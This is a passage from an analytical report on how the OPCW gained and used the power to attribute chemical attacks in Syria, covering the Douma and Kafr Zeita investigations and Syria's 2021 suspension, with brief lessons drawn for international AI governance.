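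Wanting to read the report before renewing the mandate was reasonable in itself, and Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that his country would accept clear and incontrovertible evidence of guilt. Those who wanted to renew the mandate first had a practical reason for hurrying, because the Mechanism had lost experienced staff and months of work to a late renewal in 2016.

After the report came out, Russia vetoed a second American draft on 16 November. UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* reports that an alternative text, drafted by Russia and put forward by Bolivia, got only four votes. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the Mechanism for 30 days, and the mandate expired. This last veto is hard to reconcile with Russia's request for more time, which the extension would have provided.

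Russia could end the Mechanism without a majority because the mandate had an expiry date, so it only had to block the renewal. An AI trigger authority would be just as vulnerable if its mandate expired every year or two and a single powerful state could block an extension.

### The special session of June 2018

Over the following months, several attempts to restart attribution in the Security Council failed, and its supporters looked for another forum. In January 2018 France launched a partnership of mostly Western states to name and punish users of chemical weapons. In March a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter, and Britain blamed Russia. The Fact-Finding Mission could investigate an April attack on the Syrian town of Douma but could not say who was responsible.

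On 29 May Britain and ten other states asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties. More than 64 states backed the request, enough to convene one. Britain circulated a draft decision on 13 June and a revised one on 22 June, and the Conference voted on 27 June. India complained that two weeks left no time for proper consultation, and some governments would have preferred to wait for the regular Conference in November.

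According to Meier, Russia, Iran and Syria tried to delay the session with "procedural tricks". Even the agenda went to a vote, which they lost 98 to 9. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018) lists five amendments to the British draft, from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi. None got more than 23 votes. Russia and China dropped their own draft in favour of Burundi's, which Burundi withdrew after the British text passed.

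The Conference adopted the British text by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Abstentions did not count as votes cast, so the necessary two-thirds majority was 71 of 106 votes. But the text would have failed if 18 of the abstainers had voted against it.

The choice of forum was therefore crucial. If the Conference had required the support of two thirds of all members, as the Executive Council does, Britain would have needed 129 votes.

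Not all the opponents were protecting Syria. India voted against the decision, but it had also voted against Kazakhstan's amendment. It worried that voting would damage the OPCW's habit of deciding by consensus. It also objected that the decision gave the Director-General, as an individual, "unprecedented and unchecked powers" (quoted in *Strengthening Global Regimes*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2020).

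### What the decision allows

The power comes from paragraph 10 of the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (C-SS-4/DEC.3, 2018). Under that paragraph, the Technical Secretariat "shall put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

The Secretariat can investigate an incident only if the Fact-Finding Mission has determined that someone used chemical weapons, or probably did, and the Joint Investigative Mechanism has not issued a report on the case. The Investigation and Identification Team, which works under the Director-General, carries out the investigations. In OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019), the Secretariat relaxed the condition about the Mechanism, excluding only cases in which it had "reached a conclusion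 on attribution". This gives the team slightly more scope than the Conference's wording, because it can reopen a case that the Mechanism examined without naming anyone.

By June 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed at least 39 incidents of use or likely use of chemical weapons. The Mechanism had attributed six, which left 33 for the team. The team chose nine to investigate first, based on the number of casualties, the information already collected, the chances of finding more information and the type of chemical. The nine included three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017 and the attack on Douma.

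The team's reports go to the OPCW's Executive Council and to the UN Secretary-General. The Secretariat must also preserve its information and share it with a separate UN body that prepares criminal cases on Syria. The team cannot convict anyone, and it wrote in its first report in 2020 that it had no authority to "make final findings of non-compliance". Those findings are still up to the Executive Council or the Conference. This partly answers India's objection, since the Director-General can name a state but cannot penalise it.

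The Conference had already gone quite far towards making its own determination. In paragraph 7 it noted that Syria's use of chemical weapons established, "by direct implication", that the country had failed to declare and destroy all its stocks. It based this on the Mechanism's reports, which the Security Council had never endorsed. Russia complained that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of a body it had neither created nor controlled.

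Outside Syria the new power is much weaker. A state investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory can ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the culprits, but a government that gassed its own citizens would presumably not ask. The new team could investigate attacks in Syria without the government's consent, although Syria could still keep investigators out of the country.

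### Russia's legal objection

The Russian Foreign Ministry (2018) called the decision illegitimate on the day of the vote. Two days later it added to its argument in Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018). Taken together, the two statements argue as follows:

1. The OPCW's organs have only the powers that the Convention gives them.
2. No clause of the Convention provides for a mechanism to determine who used chemical weapons.
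3. The Conference cannot add such a power by a vote, so the members would have to amend the Convention under Article XV.
4. Only the Security Council may coerce states, and attribution is a major element of that power.

The ministry also alleged bribery and blackmail, without giving examples, and pointed out that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. That figure is correct, but it includes every state that abstained or was absent.

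The supporters relied on several parts of the Convention. Under Article VIII, the Conference considers any matter within the Convention's scope, reviews compliance and acts to promote the treaty's purpose, which includes excluding "completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons". Under a Verification Annex rule on investigating alleged use, inspectors are to report information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The wording of paragraph 10 closely follows this rule. Üzümcü argued in May 2018 that there was "nothing in the Convention that precludes such a role".

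### Which side has the better case

Both sides can accept that the OPCW has only the powers its members gave it. Üzümcü's argument is therefore weak on its own, because an organisation needs a basis for a power, not just the absence of a ban. The size of the majority does not help either, because the International Court of Justice has held that a properly conducted vote cannot validate a decision outside an organisation's powers.

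Russia is right that no clause mentions attribution. But the ministry described the OPCW as a body that gives technical help with destroying arsenals and carries out verification, which leaves out the rules on investigating alleged use. Those rules support most of the case for letting the OPCW name attackers, but not all of it, because a weapon's origin does not always identify the attacker. Rebels, for example, could fire a shell that they had captured from the army.

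The best basis for closing this gap is paragraph 37 of Article VIII, under which the Secretariat also carries out functions "delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council". Oddly, the decision's preamble cites that paragraph only for the Secretariat's verification work and omits the words about delegation.

Orakhelashvili (2020), a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, makes a better case against the decision than the Russian ministry did in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*. He concedes that attribution is not inherently outside the OPCW's competence or reserved to the Security Council. His main objection is that the Conference gave the task to the Secretariat. In his view, the Secretariat's role is to assist, and it must take unresolved doubts about compliance to the Executive Council rather than settle them itself. The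 Conference has broad powers and might have set up a body of its own instead.

This argument is less persuasive than it first appears. If the Conference could arrange attribution itself, the wording on delegation seems to let it assign the work to the Secretariat, and the team does report to the Executive Council. Orakhelashvili also argues that verification concerns the possession of chemical weapons and not their use, which is hard to reconcile with the rules on alleged use. He adds that the OPCW did not think attribution essential after chemical attacks in Iraq in the early 1990s, but the Convention, which created the OPCW, only entered into force in 1997.

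He has a stronger case when he calls the decision a "blank cheque". The Conference set no standard of proof and no procedure for handling findings that members believe are wrong. The team later chose its own standard, "reasonable grounds". To reject one of the team's findings, the Conference would need consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority.

Russia's claim that naming attackers intrudes on the Security Council's powers is the weakest part of its case. Naming an attacker does not coerce anyone, and IAEA inspectors have long reported breaches by named states without claiming any of the Council's powers. The claim also undermines Russia's suggestion of an amendment, because the ministry said an amendment would intrude on the Council's competence too. Russia was in effect offering its opponents two lawful routes, an amendment and a Security Council decision. It could block either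 one, since a single negative vote defeats an amendment under Article XV and Russia has a veto in the Council.

The claim still has a practical point behind it, because the Security Council had ordered Syria to co-operate with the Joint Investigative Mechanism. For the new team, the Secretariat could only cite members' general duty to assist the OPCW, and Syria refused to recognise or help the team. The supporters had protected attribution from a veto, but they lost the Council's binding order to co-operate.

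An AI treaty could avoid much of the legal dispute by explicitly giving its technical staff their powers from the start, as MIRI's drafts do with the power to order a pause. The drafters would then have to settle the standard of proof and the procedure for handling errors, which the OPCW's members left open.

### The attempts to stop the team in November 2018

The decision had not provided a budget for using the new power, so Russia and its allies had another chance to oppose it when the Conference met again on 19 and 20 November. A Russian-Chinese proposal to restrict the new powers failed by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions, according to al-bab's *Syria chemical attacks*. The opposition had grown slightly since June. Algeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe, which had not voted against the British text, now sided with Russia and China.

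The 2019 budget was potentially more dangerous to the team, which could not work without staff. The Moscow Times' *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails* (2018), a Reuters report, notes that members had never before voted on a budget and usually passed it by consensus. Russia and Iran proposed amendments, all of which failed, and the budget passed by 99 votes to 27. It got 17 more votes than the June decision, probably because it also paid for the rest of the OPCW's work.

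The sums for the team were small. Russian reports put the extra money at $2.4 million, and the Secretariat planned to raise about €1.3 million more through voluntary contributions. Orakhelashvili argues that spending on an unlawful task is not a valid expense of the organisation, which would give members a reason to refuse their share. A member loses its vote once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years, but a state that withheld only its share of the team's funding would take a very long time to owe that much.

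By June 2019 the team was staffed by investigators and supporting personnel from 13 countries. None of these countries was a permanent member of the Security Council, and one, South Africa, had voted against creating the team.

Russia and Syria had more success where a minority could block the outcome. The Convention's five-yearly Review Conference began the day after the budget vote and needed consensus to adopt a final document. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that it ended without one because states disagreed over Syria and attribution. Syria opposed any mention of the Joint Investigative Mechanism's findings. SIPRI found in 2020 that Russia still did not recognise the June decision and raised the dispute whenever a discussion or document referred to it, including each new budget.

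## How did the OPCW's investigators reach their findings, and how were those findings challenged?

The Investigation and Identification Team, which Russia had tried to stop in 2018, issued five reports between April 2020 and January 2026. It held the Syrian air force responsible for six chemical attacks and Islamic State for one. The team has strong evidence that the chlorine at Douma and Kafr Zeita came from cylinders that had fallen from the air. Its evidence for where the Kafr Zeita helicopter took off is weaker. Critics' strongest objection is to how the OPCW treated two of its own inspectors who dissented over Douma. Their claim that rebels staged that attack is much weaker.

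### How the team works

In its report on Douma, the OPCW (2023) limits the job of its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) to establishing facts. The team is not a court, "nor does the IIT have the authority to make final findings of non-compliance."

The team cannot force anyone to hand over evidence, so it depends on what governments, organisations and individuals choose to provide. It also relies heavily on the work of the Fact-Finding Mission, which had already established that an attack took place. For Kafr Zeita, more than half of the 53 witness statements came from the Mission's earlier interviews. When the team interviews people through an interpreter, professional translators later produce a full transcript to catch mistakes. The team does not pay the groups that put it in touch with witnesses, and it asks them to ensure that nobody has pressured those witnesses.

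These groups are not neutral about the war. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, which spent years documenting abuses by Bashar al-Assad's government, calls itself a primary source in all the team's reports (SNHR, 2026). A sceptic can fairly ask whether such groups steer investigators towards witnesses who support their case. Physical evidence, such as the chemistry of a piece of concrete, therefore matters a great deal because witnesses cannot change it.

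The OPCW sends samples to designated laboratories, which have passed its proficiency tests. Its staff split and seal the samples and add control samples whose contents they know, so they can detect a laboratory that wrongly finds traces of chlorine in everything. Other specialists study dents, valves and markings on the munitions, and run computer simulations of how the munitions might have fallen.

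To find out who dropped a munition, the team compares satellite images of airbases with flight observations and the accounts of "spotters", who watched aircraft and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn people of attacks. For Douma, it had observation data showing 28 take-offs by Soviet-designed Mi-8/17 transport helicopters on the day before the attack.

The team writes down rival explanations at the start and tests each one. For Douma, it tested whether someone had dropped the cylinders from the air, launched them from the ground, brought chemical weapons to the site, or used conventional weapons and added chemicals later to fake an attack. It also considered whether a unit might have acted without orders.

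The team's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. The team gives no percentage and relies on how well all the evidence fits together. This is sensible if the pieces are independent, since several weak clues can then make a strong case, but it works less well if many of them come from the same people. Outsiders can only partly check whether the evidence is independent, because the team does not name its experts and confines some paragraphs to a classified annex for member states.

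### The five reports

The first report covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah within a week. Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime* (2020) reproduces its findings, including that the attacks involved two bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin. The second report covered Saraqib. According to Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021), the team concluded that a helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder there.

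| Report | Attack | Weapon | Attributed to | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin bombs from jets on 24 and 30 March; chlorine cylinder from a helicopter on 25 March | Syrian air force | At least 106 affected |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine cylinder from a helicopter | Syrian air force | At least 12 affected |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Two chlorine cylinders from at least one helicopter | Syrian air force | 43 killed, dozens more affected |
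| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard in artillery shells | Islamic State | At least 11 affected |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine cylinder from a helicopter | Syrian air force | 35 named people injured, dozens more affected |

The quickest of these reports came out three years after the attack, and the Kafr Zeita report took more than nine. Much of the delay came from the war and from waiting for the Fact-Finding Mission to finish. An AI trigger authority that had to stop a training run in progress would need to investigate much faster.

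### Kafr Zeita: from a cylinder to a helicopter

In the autumn of 2016, rebels were trying to advance on the city of Hama, and some used caves in a valley outside Kafr Zeita as command posts. On the evening of 1 October, people there heard a helicopter and then an impact without the usual explosion. Many noticed a smell like chlorine-based cleaning products. The OPCW (2026) reported in January 2026 that at least 62 people had symptoms, 35 of whom received hospital treatment, and that nobody died.

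The team had one big advantage in this case because it had the cylinder. The Fact-Finding Mission received it in April 2017, six months after the attack, and the OPCW has kept it ever since. Others held the cylinder during those six months, but a munitions specialist matched it to photographs from the morning after the attack.

The markings on the cylinder show that a Chinese company made it in 2001 to hold chlorine. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) added a note to the list of markings to point out that industrial gas cylinders have multiple uses, presumably so that nobody would treat the company's name as evidence against it. The markings alone could not prove what the cylinder held in 2016, but two laboratories found a high concentration of chloride in the rust inside it. Chlorine leaves chloride behind when it reacts with metal.

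The team then examined how the gas had come out. Rust from the cylinder's neck contained 1.4 to 1.9 milligrams of chloride per gram, about seven times as much as rust from its body. The team also commissioned research to find a chemical marker that chlorine leaves in this type of paint. The marker was 21 times more concentrated near the neck than further down. Both results fit gas escaping from a broken top. But rust on the base ring also contained more chloride than rust on the body. The team attributes this to the cylinder tumbling down a slope after impact, which would have spread the gas.

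One piece of evidence for chlorine gas is the color of the broken brass valve. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine gas strips zinc from its surface, leaving reddish copper. The valve was red-brown in photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack. In a laboratory test, chlorine gas turned similar brass red-brown within 30 minutes, while bleach turned it black-green and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly in a day.

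The colour also helped to test whether someone had planted a cylinder from an earlier attack. A grey-white crust eventually covers the red surface. At Saraqib, a similar valve was red less than 12 hours after the attack and visibly corroded 14 days later. The red colour therefore meant that the Kafr Zeita cylinder had released its gas recently, and the team knew of no other recent cylinder attack nearby. This single comparison does not show exactly how many days the red colour lasts, but it makes it hard to believe that someone kept an old cylinder for months and then planted it.

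Someone could instead have brought an empty commercial cylinder and damaged it on purpose. The Mission found no traces of explosives on the cylinder, and a ballistics expert thought reproducing the bulge in its nose would have taken very sophisticated skills. Anyone staging this would also have needed several chemicals to imitate the traces on the steel, paint and brass.

The ballistics expert simulated impacts on rocky ground to find out how the cylinder had arrived. The damage matched an impact at 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the ground. The valley's sides rise only 20 to 30 metres above its floor. Without air resistance, an object that falls 30 metres reaches about 24 metres per second. It would have to fall more than 700 metres to reach 120, so rolling the cylinder off the ridge could not have produced that impact.

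A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulations of drops from aircraft, which left three possibilities:

- a helicopter flying very slowly, at 10 metres per second, at a height of more than 800 metres;
- a helicopter near its top speed of 70 metres per second, at more than 550 metres;
- an aeroplane flying at about 110 metres per second, at no more than 150 metres.

The team ruled out the aeroplane because it would have had to fly unusually slowly and from the north-west to the south-east, which did not match any flight path witnesses described. Twenty witnesses said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The rebels had no crewed aircraft. Only a few helicopter types could carry a munition of this size and let a crew push it out of the back, and the team settled on the Mi-8/17.

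### Whose helicopter was it?

The team's case that the helicopter was Syrian and came from Hama is weaker than its case that there was a helicopter. The team began with 13 airbases within range. Rebels held six of them, one was too close to the front line, and two had no Mi-8/17 helicopters. Of the remaining four, the team chose Hama mainly because witnesses, including at least five spotters, pointed to it.

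The team had no comprehensive record of flights that evening, which it attributed partly to the spotter network around Hama being new and not yet fully working. This reasonably explains the gap, but it also makes the spotters' agreement about Hama slightly weaker evidence. The team had also received recordings of what may have been radio traffic between the pilot and flight control at Hama, but it could not authenticate them.

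Russia also flew Mi-8/17 helicopters in Syria, and the Russian and Syrian air forces together controlled the airspace over Kafr Zeita. The team found no information that anyone other than the Syrian air force had operated the helicopter used in this attack. Because that is weaker than positive evidence of Syrian involvement, the team also relied on the pattern of attacks. Its earlier reports had found that Syrian helicopters dropped similar cylinders on Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma. Governments that reject those findings will not be persuaded by the comparison, but the Joint Investigative Mechanism had independently attributed three other chlorine attacks to Syrian government helicopters.

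The munition's design provides better support. The cylinder sat in a metal cradle with three fins, which helped it land nose first. The attack on Kafr Zeita was the first documented use of this design, and Syrian forces later used it as their standard. A hoaxer in 2016 would have copied a munition that Syria was already known to use, and could hardly have guessed which design Syria would use next.

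The team attributed the flight to the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit to which the air force had assigned some of the helicopters at Hama. The team had information that Syria's high command had given field commanders authority to use chlorine, but it could not establish who ordered this attack.

### What Syria's cooperation changed

Assad's government ignored the team's request for information on Kafr Zeita in June 2024. Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later, a member of the team entered the country for the first time, with a delegation led by the OPCW's Director-General, and Syria's new president promised unrestricted access. In September 2025 his officials gave the team documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations.

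The effect on the evidence was smaller than one might expect. Security and logistical problems kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita before the investigation ended, though its experts thought nine years of damage had left little to find there. The documents from Syria included flight records for Hama airbase on the day of the attack, which show no Mi-8/17 taking off at a matching time.

Experts told the team that leaving a chemical mission out of the official log would fit Syria's secrecy practices. That is plausible, but the records still count a little against the finding, since the team would surely have treated a matching flight as strong confirmation. The more often officers left such missions out, the less the records count against it. One could test this by checking whether the log also omits the flight for a chemical attack that other evidence had already traced to Hama, such as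 the one on Ltamenah in March 2017. The published report mentions no such test.

The flight's absence from the log does suggest that the new government was handing over genuine papers. It had strong reason to want Assad's forces found guilty, and anyone forging a log for that purpose would have included the helicopter.

Syria's cooperation after Assad fell probably mattered more politically. His government had complained about findings while refusing to help investigators. For Kafr Zeita, it had offered only denials and the argument that a chemical attack on an open valley would have been militarily pointless. The team still considered that argument after his fall, although the Syrian government no longer made it.

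### What the dissenting inspectors argued about Douma

Critics of the findings on Syria disputed the evidence, accused the OPCW of suppressing dissent among its own staff, and denied that the team had any right to investigate. They raised all three objections in the case of Douma.

In April 2018 Douma was the last rebel-held town in Eastern Ghouta, a besieged area near Damascus. On the evening of 7 April, during a government offensive, 43 people died in a residential building that inspectors later called Location 2. There was a yellow cylinder on its roof and a second on a bed in an empty apartment nearby, at Location 4. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response, so if the attack was a hoax, their reason for the bombing was false.

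The Fact-Finding Mission concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. The leaks that followed concerned this report. The Investigation and Identification Team published its own report almost four years after the mission's.

In May 2019 a group of academics critical of Western policy on Syria published an assessment by Ian Henderson, an engineer and experienced OPCW inspector who had examined the cylinders in Douma. Henderson thought the hole in the roof at Location 2 looked more like damage from a mortar or rocket than from a falling cylinder. At Location 4, he could not see how the cylinder had come through the ceiling with its valve intact and its fins bent as he observed. He concluded that someone had more probably placed both cylinders by hand.

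Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped write the Mission's first draft report, argued that the chemical evidence did not show that gas had escaped from the cylinders. The samples contained only tiny amounts of chlorinated compounds, in some cases a few parts per billion, which he said could have come from household bleach or other sources. In June 2018 he complained by email that managers had edited the draft in a way that misrepresented the facts. WikiLeaks published the email in November 2019.

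He also raised the cause of death. That June, Whelan and colleagues had consulted toxicologists in Germany, who ruled out chlorine, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*. Many victims had foam at the mouth, which chlorine was thought to produce only after several hours. They had also collapsed close together inside the building, although people normally try to get away from chlorine's strong smell. The Mission's final report left the trip to Germany out of its timeline. In August 2019 Whelan wrote to two colleagues who had been on the trip that "a satisfactory explanation has to be provided".

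### The inquiry of February 2020

The OPCW commissioned an inquiry into the leaks, and Fernando Arias, its Director-General, presented the results on 6 February 2020. The investigators called Henderson Inspector A and Whelan Inspector B. They found that Henderson was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had played only a minor supporting role. They described his assessment as a personal document, written without authorisation and with incomplete information. Whelan had stayed at the command post in Damascus and left the OPCW in August 2018, before the Mission did most of its analysis. Arias said that the two were not whistle-blowers and that he stood by the Mission's report.

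Whelan left in August, so he could not have seen the work of the following six months, including studies by outside engineers who thought the damage was consistent with falling cylinders. This is a good reason to give his overall judgement less weight. But he had been at the meeting in Germany, so his early departure does not explain what happened to the toxicologists' advice.

Critics replied that the inquiry had investigated a breach of confidentiality and avoided the scientific dispute. They cited leaked papers that listed Henderson among the mission's personnel, and noted that he had inspected the cylinders himself. In January 2020 he had told an informal meeting of Security Council members that most of the people who wrote the final report had never been to Douma. José Bustani, whom member states had forced out as Director-General in 2002, joined calls for the OPCW to hear all the inspectors.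 In October 2020 Russia invited him to brief the Security Council, but the Council voted against letting him speak.

The critics were right about the inquiry, because whether Henderson formally belonged to the mission does not affect whether a cylinder could fit through a hole. The OPCW could have published his objections alongside the other engineers' point-by-point answer, and explained why it preferred later toxicological advice to the advice from June 2018. Doing so would not have shown that managers had falsified the conclusion, since organisations often overrule their own experts for good reasons. But by discussing the dissenters' status first, the OPCW made an ordinary scientific disagreement look like a cover-up.

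The dissenters did not get the report withdrawn, but they gave Syria and Russia doubts from inspectors with no obvious reason to help Assad, which those governments could not have produced themselves. AI safety institutes should expect similar disagreement among their own evaluators about whether a model is dangerous, and would do better to publish it with the finding.

### How the 2023 report tested the claim of staging

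Syria and Russia maintained that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in rebel areas, had staged the attack with Western support. The Investigation and Identification Team could not visit Douma or examine the cylinders. Syria had said in 2018 that it was keeping the cylinders in a secure place for its own investigation. In July 2021 it reported that an airstrike on a military site had destroyed them the month before. The team had to rely on the Mission's samples, measurements and photographs, and on new analyses.

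Its best new evidence was chemical. Chlorine atoms can attach one at a time to phenol, a compound found in many materials. Bleach can add up to three, which makes trichlorophenol. Adding a fourth is much harder. Chlorine gas can do it at high concentration, but the team's chemist found no scientific record of bleach doing it. Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound, tetrachlorophenol, in a piece of concrete from the room below the roof cylinder at Location 2, and on a pillow cover and paint chips at Location 4.

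A third party had collected the concrete the day after the attack, and a designated laboratory first received it in July 2018. The team says it could reconstruct where the concrete had been, but a sceptic might discount the sample. The samples from Location 4 are harder to dismiss because the Mission's own inspectors took them. Russian military police were guarding both sites at the time, and the rebels had left town.

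Tetrachlorophenol also occurs as an impurity in an old wood pesticide, so the team checked for the pesticide's main ingredient. They found it in none of the samples from Location 2 and none of the relevant samples from Location 4. A control sample of concrete taken 20 metres outside the building at Location 2 contained no reportable amount of chlorinated phenols, so general contamination of the area does not explain the results.

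Conifer wood from both buildings contained trichlorophenol together with bornyl chloride, a compound that forms when chlorine reacts with conifer resin. Chlorine gas is the only single chemical known to produce both. To imitate this with other substances, someone would have had to apply bleach and hydrochloric acid separately, rinsing the wood thoroughly in between. Scientists did not generally know about this combination of compounds in 2018, so a hoaxer would have had no reason to fake it.

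One experiment bears on Whelan's point about tiny amounts. A small trace of trichlorophenol might mean that little chlorine was present, or that the wood contained little for chlorine to react with. A laboratory exposed pieces of the same wood to concentrated chlorine and measured how much more trichlorophenol formed. The level rose a hundredfold in some samples but only fivefold in others, which suggested that the latter had already been heavily exposed. The heavily exposed pieces from Location 2 came from floor height and the others from about two metres up. Chlorine is heavier than air, so this is the pattern one would expect from a real gas cloud.

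The OPCW report is less decisive on the cause of death. A new toxicologist reviewed anonymous accounts from 55 people and found them consistent with a sudden, large release of chlorine. According to the team, concentrations in the building reached at least 1,000 parts per million, and levels above 400 can kill within minutes. In two computer models, the gas made escape almost impossible from the third floor after about 20 seconds and from the second floor after a minute. Some people climbed towards the source because they had learned to go to higher ground during chemical attacks.

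This offers an answer to why people did not get out. However, the models start from the assumption that the cylinder released its chlorine into the building, so they show that the official account is possible but cannot independently confirm it. The team also accepted that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine. The team's toxicology section does not discuss the June 2018 advice from Germany, so it leaves Whelan's request for an explanation unanswered.

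The team also considered whether rebels had killed the victims elsewhere and moved the bodies. It saw no wounds, and rigor mortis in the early hours of 8 April suggested that the victims had died no more than 9 to 16 hours before. That range fits the time of the attack, but the longer end also allows for deaths earlier, on the afternoon of 7 April. Without the chemical evidence, the timing does not rule out a hoax.

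To study the cylinders, the team commissioned drop trials from two institutions and simulated almost 80,000 trajectories. It concluded that the cylinder at Location 2 had hit the roof without fully penetrating it and released its gas rapidly into the building. Its valve had snapped off, which does not fit with someone unscrewing it by hand. A video from an hour after the attack showed frost on the metal, as expected when liquefied gas escapes quickly. At Location 4 the valve had largely survived, which Henderson had found hard to explain. The team took this to be why the gas there leaked out slowly.

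Syria and Russia had argued that a chemical attack made no military sense for a side that was already winning. But talks with Jaysh al-Islam, the rebel group that held Douma, had broken down on 6 April, and the group agreed to surrender the morning after the attack. People with knowledge of the talks told the team that the attack played a key part in that decision.

Henderson's questions about the holes were reasonable in 2019, and specialists can still argue about simulations of cylinders that no longer exist. But anyone who claims the attack was staged now has to explain tetrachlorophenol, treated conifer wood and a frosted cylinder in a town under bombardment. Neither Syria nor Russia has done so. The dispute over the evidence was useful because it led the team to test the hoax theory far more thoroughly in 2023 than the Mission had in 2019.

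### Refusing to deal with the team

In December 2021 the team asked Syria for information on Douma and offered to meet its officials wherever they liked, but got no reply. In January 2022 it asked Russia for any concrete evidence about the origin of the weapons. Russia enclosed none in its reply and argued that the 2018 decision creating the team's mandate was unlawful, so member states had no duty to help it.

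This was consistent with Russia's legal position but undermined its factual case. If Russia had proof of a hoax, it could have submitted it while stating that it did not recognise the team. Instead, the investigators had to reconstruct the staging theory from Russian and Syrian public statements, and could then report that nobody had given them anything to support it.

Syria combined the two approaches, disputing the facts and denying that the investigators had any standing, whatever they found. After the Saraqib report, it dismissed the charge as "fabricated" and spoke of a "so-called" investigation team, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. By using both, Syria could reject a report without addressing the evidence in it.

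The same dispute reached the Security Council on 7 February 2023, when Arias presented the Douma findings, as UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* reports. France wanted Santiago Oñate-Laborde, who had helped to write the report, to explain its technical content. The UN Security Council's official record, *The situation in the Middle East* (2023), shows that opponents urged members not to ask him questions or react to his remarks. This was an odd choice for governments that considered the report obviously false, since they could have publicly questioned someone who had helped to write it.

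Syria's refusal to recognise the team had more practical effect than the arguments about chemistry. It kept investigators out of the country for more than five years and left gaps in the evidence that Syria and its allies could criticise. It did not prevent any reports, because the team could use samples that the Fact-Finding Mission had collected and witnesses who had left Syria. The refusal also depended on who governed in Damascus, and Syria dropped it within two months of Assad's fall.

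## What did states do with the findings on Syria?

The OPCW's members acted on the first attribution report much faster than the IAEA Board had acted on Iran. The Executive Council set Syria a deadline about three months after the report, and nine months later the Conference of the States Parties suspended Syria's right to vote. Neither step changed the conduct of Bashar al-Assad's government. The weapons it had hidden were discovered only after rebels overthrew it. The members restored Syria's rights before the new government had met the conditions they had set for the old one.

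### Ninety days to declare the weapons

The Investigation and Identification Team published its report on the three Ltamenah attacks in April 2020. The Executive Council responded on 9 July with decision EC-94/DEC.2, adopted by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*. The Council needs 28 votes for a decision of this kind, so this one would have failed if two of the states that voted for it had abstained.

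The Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including sarin and any chlorine meant for use as a weapon, along with the related facilities;
- resolve every open question about the declaration of its arsenal that it made on joining the Convention.

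Syria denied carrying out the attacks, and it could not meet the first demand without admitting to them. The other two demands concerned doubts that the Secretariat had raised since 2014, so Syria could have made some progress on them without admitting anything about Ltamenah.

Syria did not act on any of the three measures. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister on 20 July to offer the Secretariat's help. He had received no reply by 14 October, when he reported that the deadline had passed, according to OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2* (2020). The Council had already decided that if Arias reported that Syria had failed to complete the measures, it would recommend that the Conference take action.

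### The suspension of April 2021

France and its partners proposed the suspension to the Conference with the support of 46 states. The Conference adopted it on 21 April 2021 as decision C-25/DEC.9, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. It was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights since its founding in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

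Under OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria lost the right to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either body or in their subsidiary organs. It remained a member with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit documents. The loss was small because Syria had only one of 193 votes and had already been losing the important votes.

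The legal ground for the suspension was that Syria had missed a deadline set by the Council. Article XII of the Convention lets the Conference suspend a state that has failed to do what the Council asked of it by a set date. This ground was narrower than the main political reason, Syria's use of poison gas, for which news reports often describe the suspension as a punishment. In Iran's case in 2005, the Board's legal ground also differed from the event that had prompted the vote, though the gap was smaller for Syria. The Conference condemned the Ltamenah attacks in the same decision and repeated its reasoning from 2018 that the use of chemical weapons proved Syria's declaration incomplete.

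The Conference's members expressed grave concern about "situations which contravene the provisions of the Convention", but the Conference never formally declared Syria to be in "non-compliance". Its decision uses that word only where it recites the Council's powers under the Convention. The statement of concern was in effect a determination of non-compliance, and the European Union treated it as one. The EU welcomed the suspension as a response to Syria's "failure to comply", according to EU Neighbours' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2021).

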